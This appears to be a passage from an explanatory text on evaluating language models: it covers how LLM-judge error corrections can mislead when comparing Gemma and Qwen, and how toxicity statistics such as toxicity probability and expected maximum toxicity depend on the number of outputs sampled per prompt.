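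Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Each figure is Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with the 95% interval in brackets:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
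| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from the true difference. Measuring the error rates separately removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

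The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so a check should have revealed the problem. The difference was less clear in mathematics, where the J values were 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for their difference included zero, but the shared correction still wrongly favoured Qwen with apparent confidence. Using the same error rates for both models can therefore mislead even when a check finds no significant difference between their error rates, particularly if the two models are close.

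Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals and, when comparing two models, the difference in J. A report should also state whether the models shared a set of labels. If J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most convenient result.

### Statistics built on repeated outputs

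Some benchmarks report toxicity over a set of outputs rather than as a rate per output. *RealToxicityPrompts*, for example, reports how often at least one of 25 outputs is toxic (the toxicity probability) and the average score of the most toxic one (the expected maximum toxicity). *Aya Model* (2024) notes that both figures rise with the number of outputs.

If each output independently has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic output among k is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

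| Outputs per prompt | Chance of at least one toxic output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 25 | 72% |
| 100 | 99% |

The expected maximum also rises with the number of outputs. Suppose one output in 20 scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.04. The average score is 0.08, but the expected maximum over 25 outputs is 0.66. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, the language model GPT-2, writing without a prompt, had an expected maximum of 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. An expected maximum therefore means little without the number of outputs.

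We can't recover the rate per output from these figures either, because the rate varies between prompts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs scored above 0.5. If every prompt had that rate, 66% of prompts would produce at least one such output in 25 attempts. If half the prompts had a rate of zero and the other half a rate of 8.4%, only 44% of prompts would. *RealToxicityPrompts* reported 48% for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. The prompts and scoring may have differed between the studies, but variation between prompts could explain the whole gap between 66% and 48%.

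Classifier errors also accumulate. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a model that never writes anything toxic will still have a toxicity probability of 22% over 25 outputs. Researchers who want to correct for such errors should therefore start from the rate per output.

The number of outputs per prompt can even change which method looks best. *RealToxicityPrompts* compared several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. PPLM, which uses a classifier to steer the model as it generates text, had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, at 0.17. Further training on non-toxic text came second, at 0.23. But PPLM was so slow that the researchers drew only 10 outputs per prompt for it, instead of 25. If its 0.17 is based on those 10 outputs, the figure for 25 could be as high as 0.37, and further training may have been the better method.
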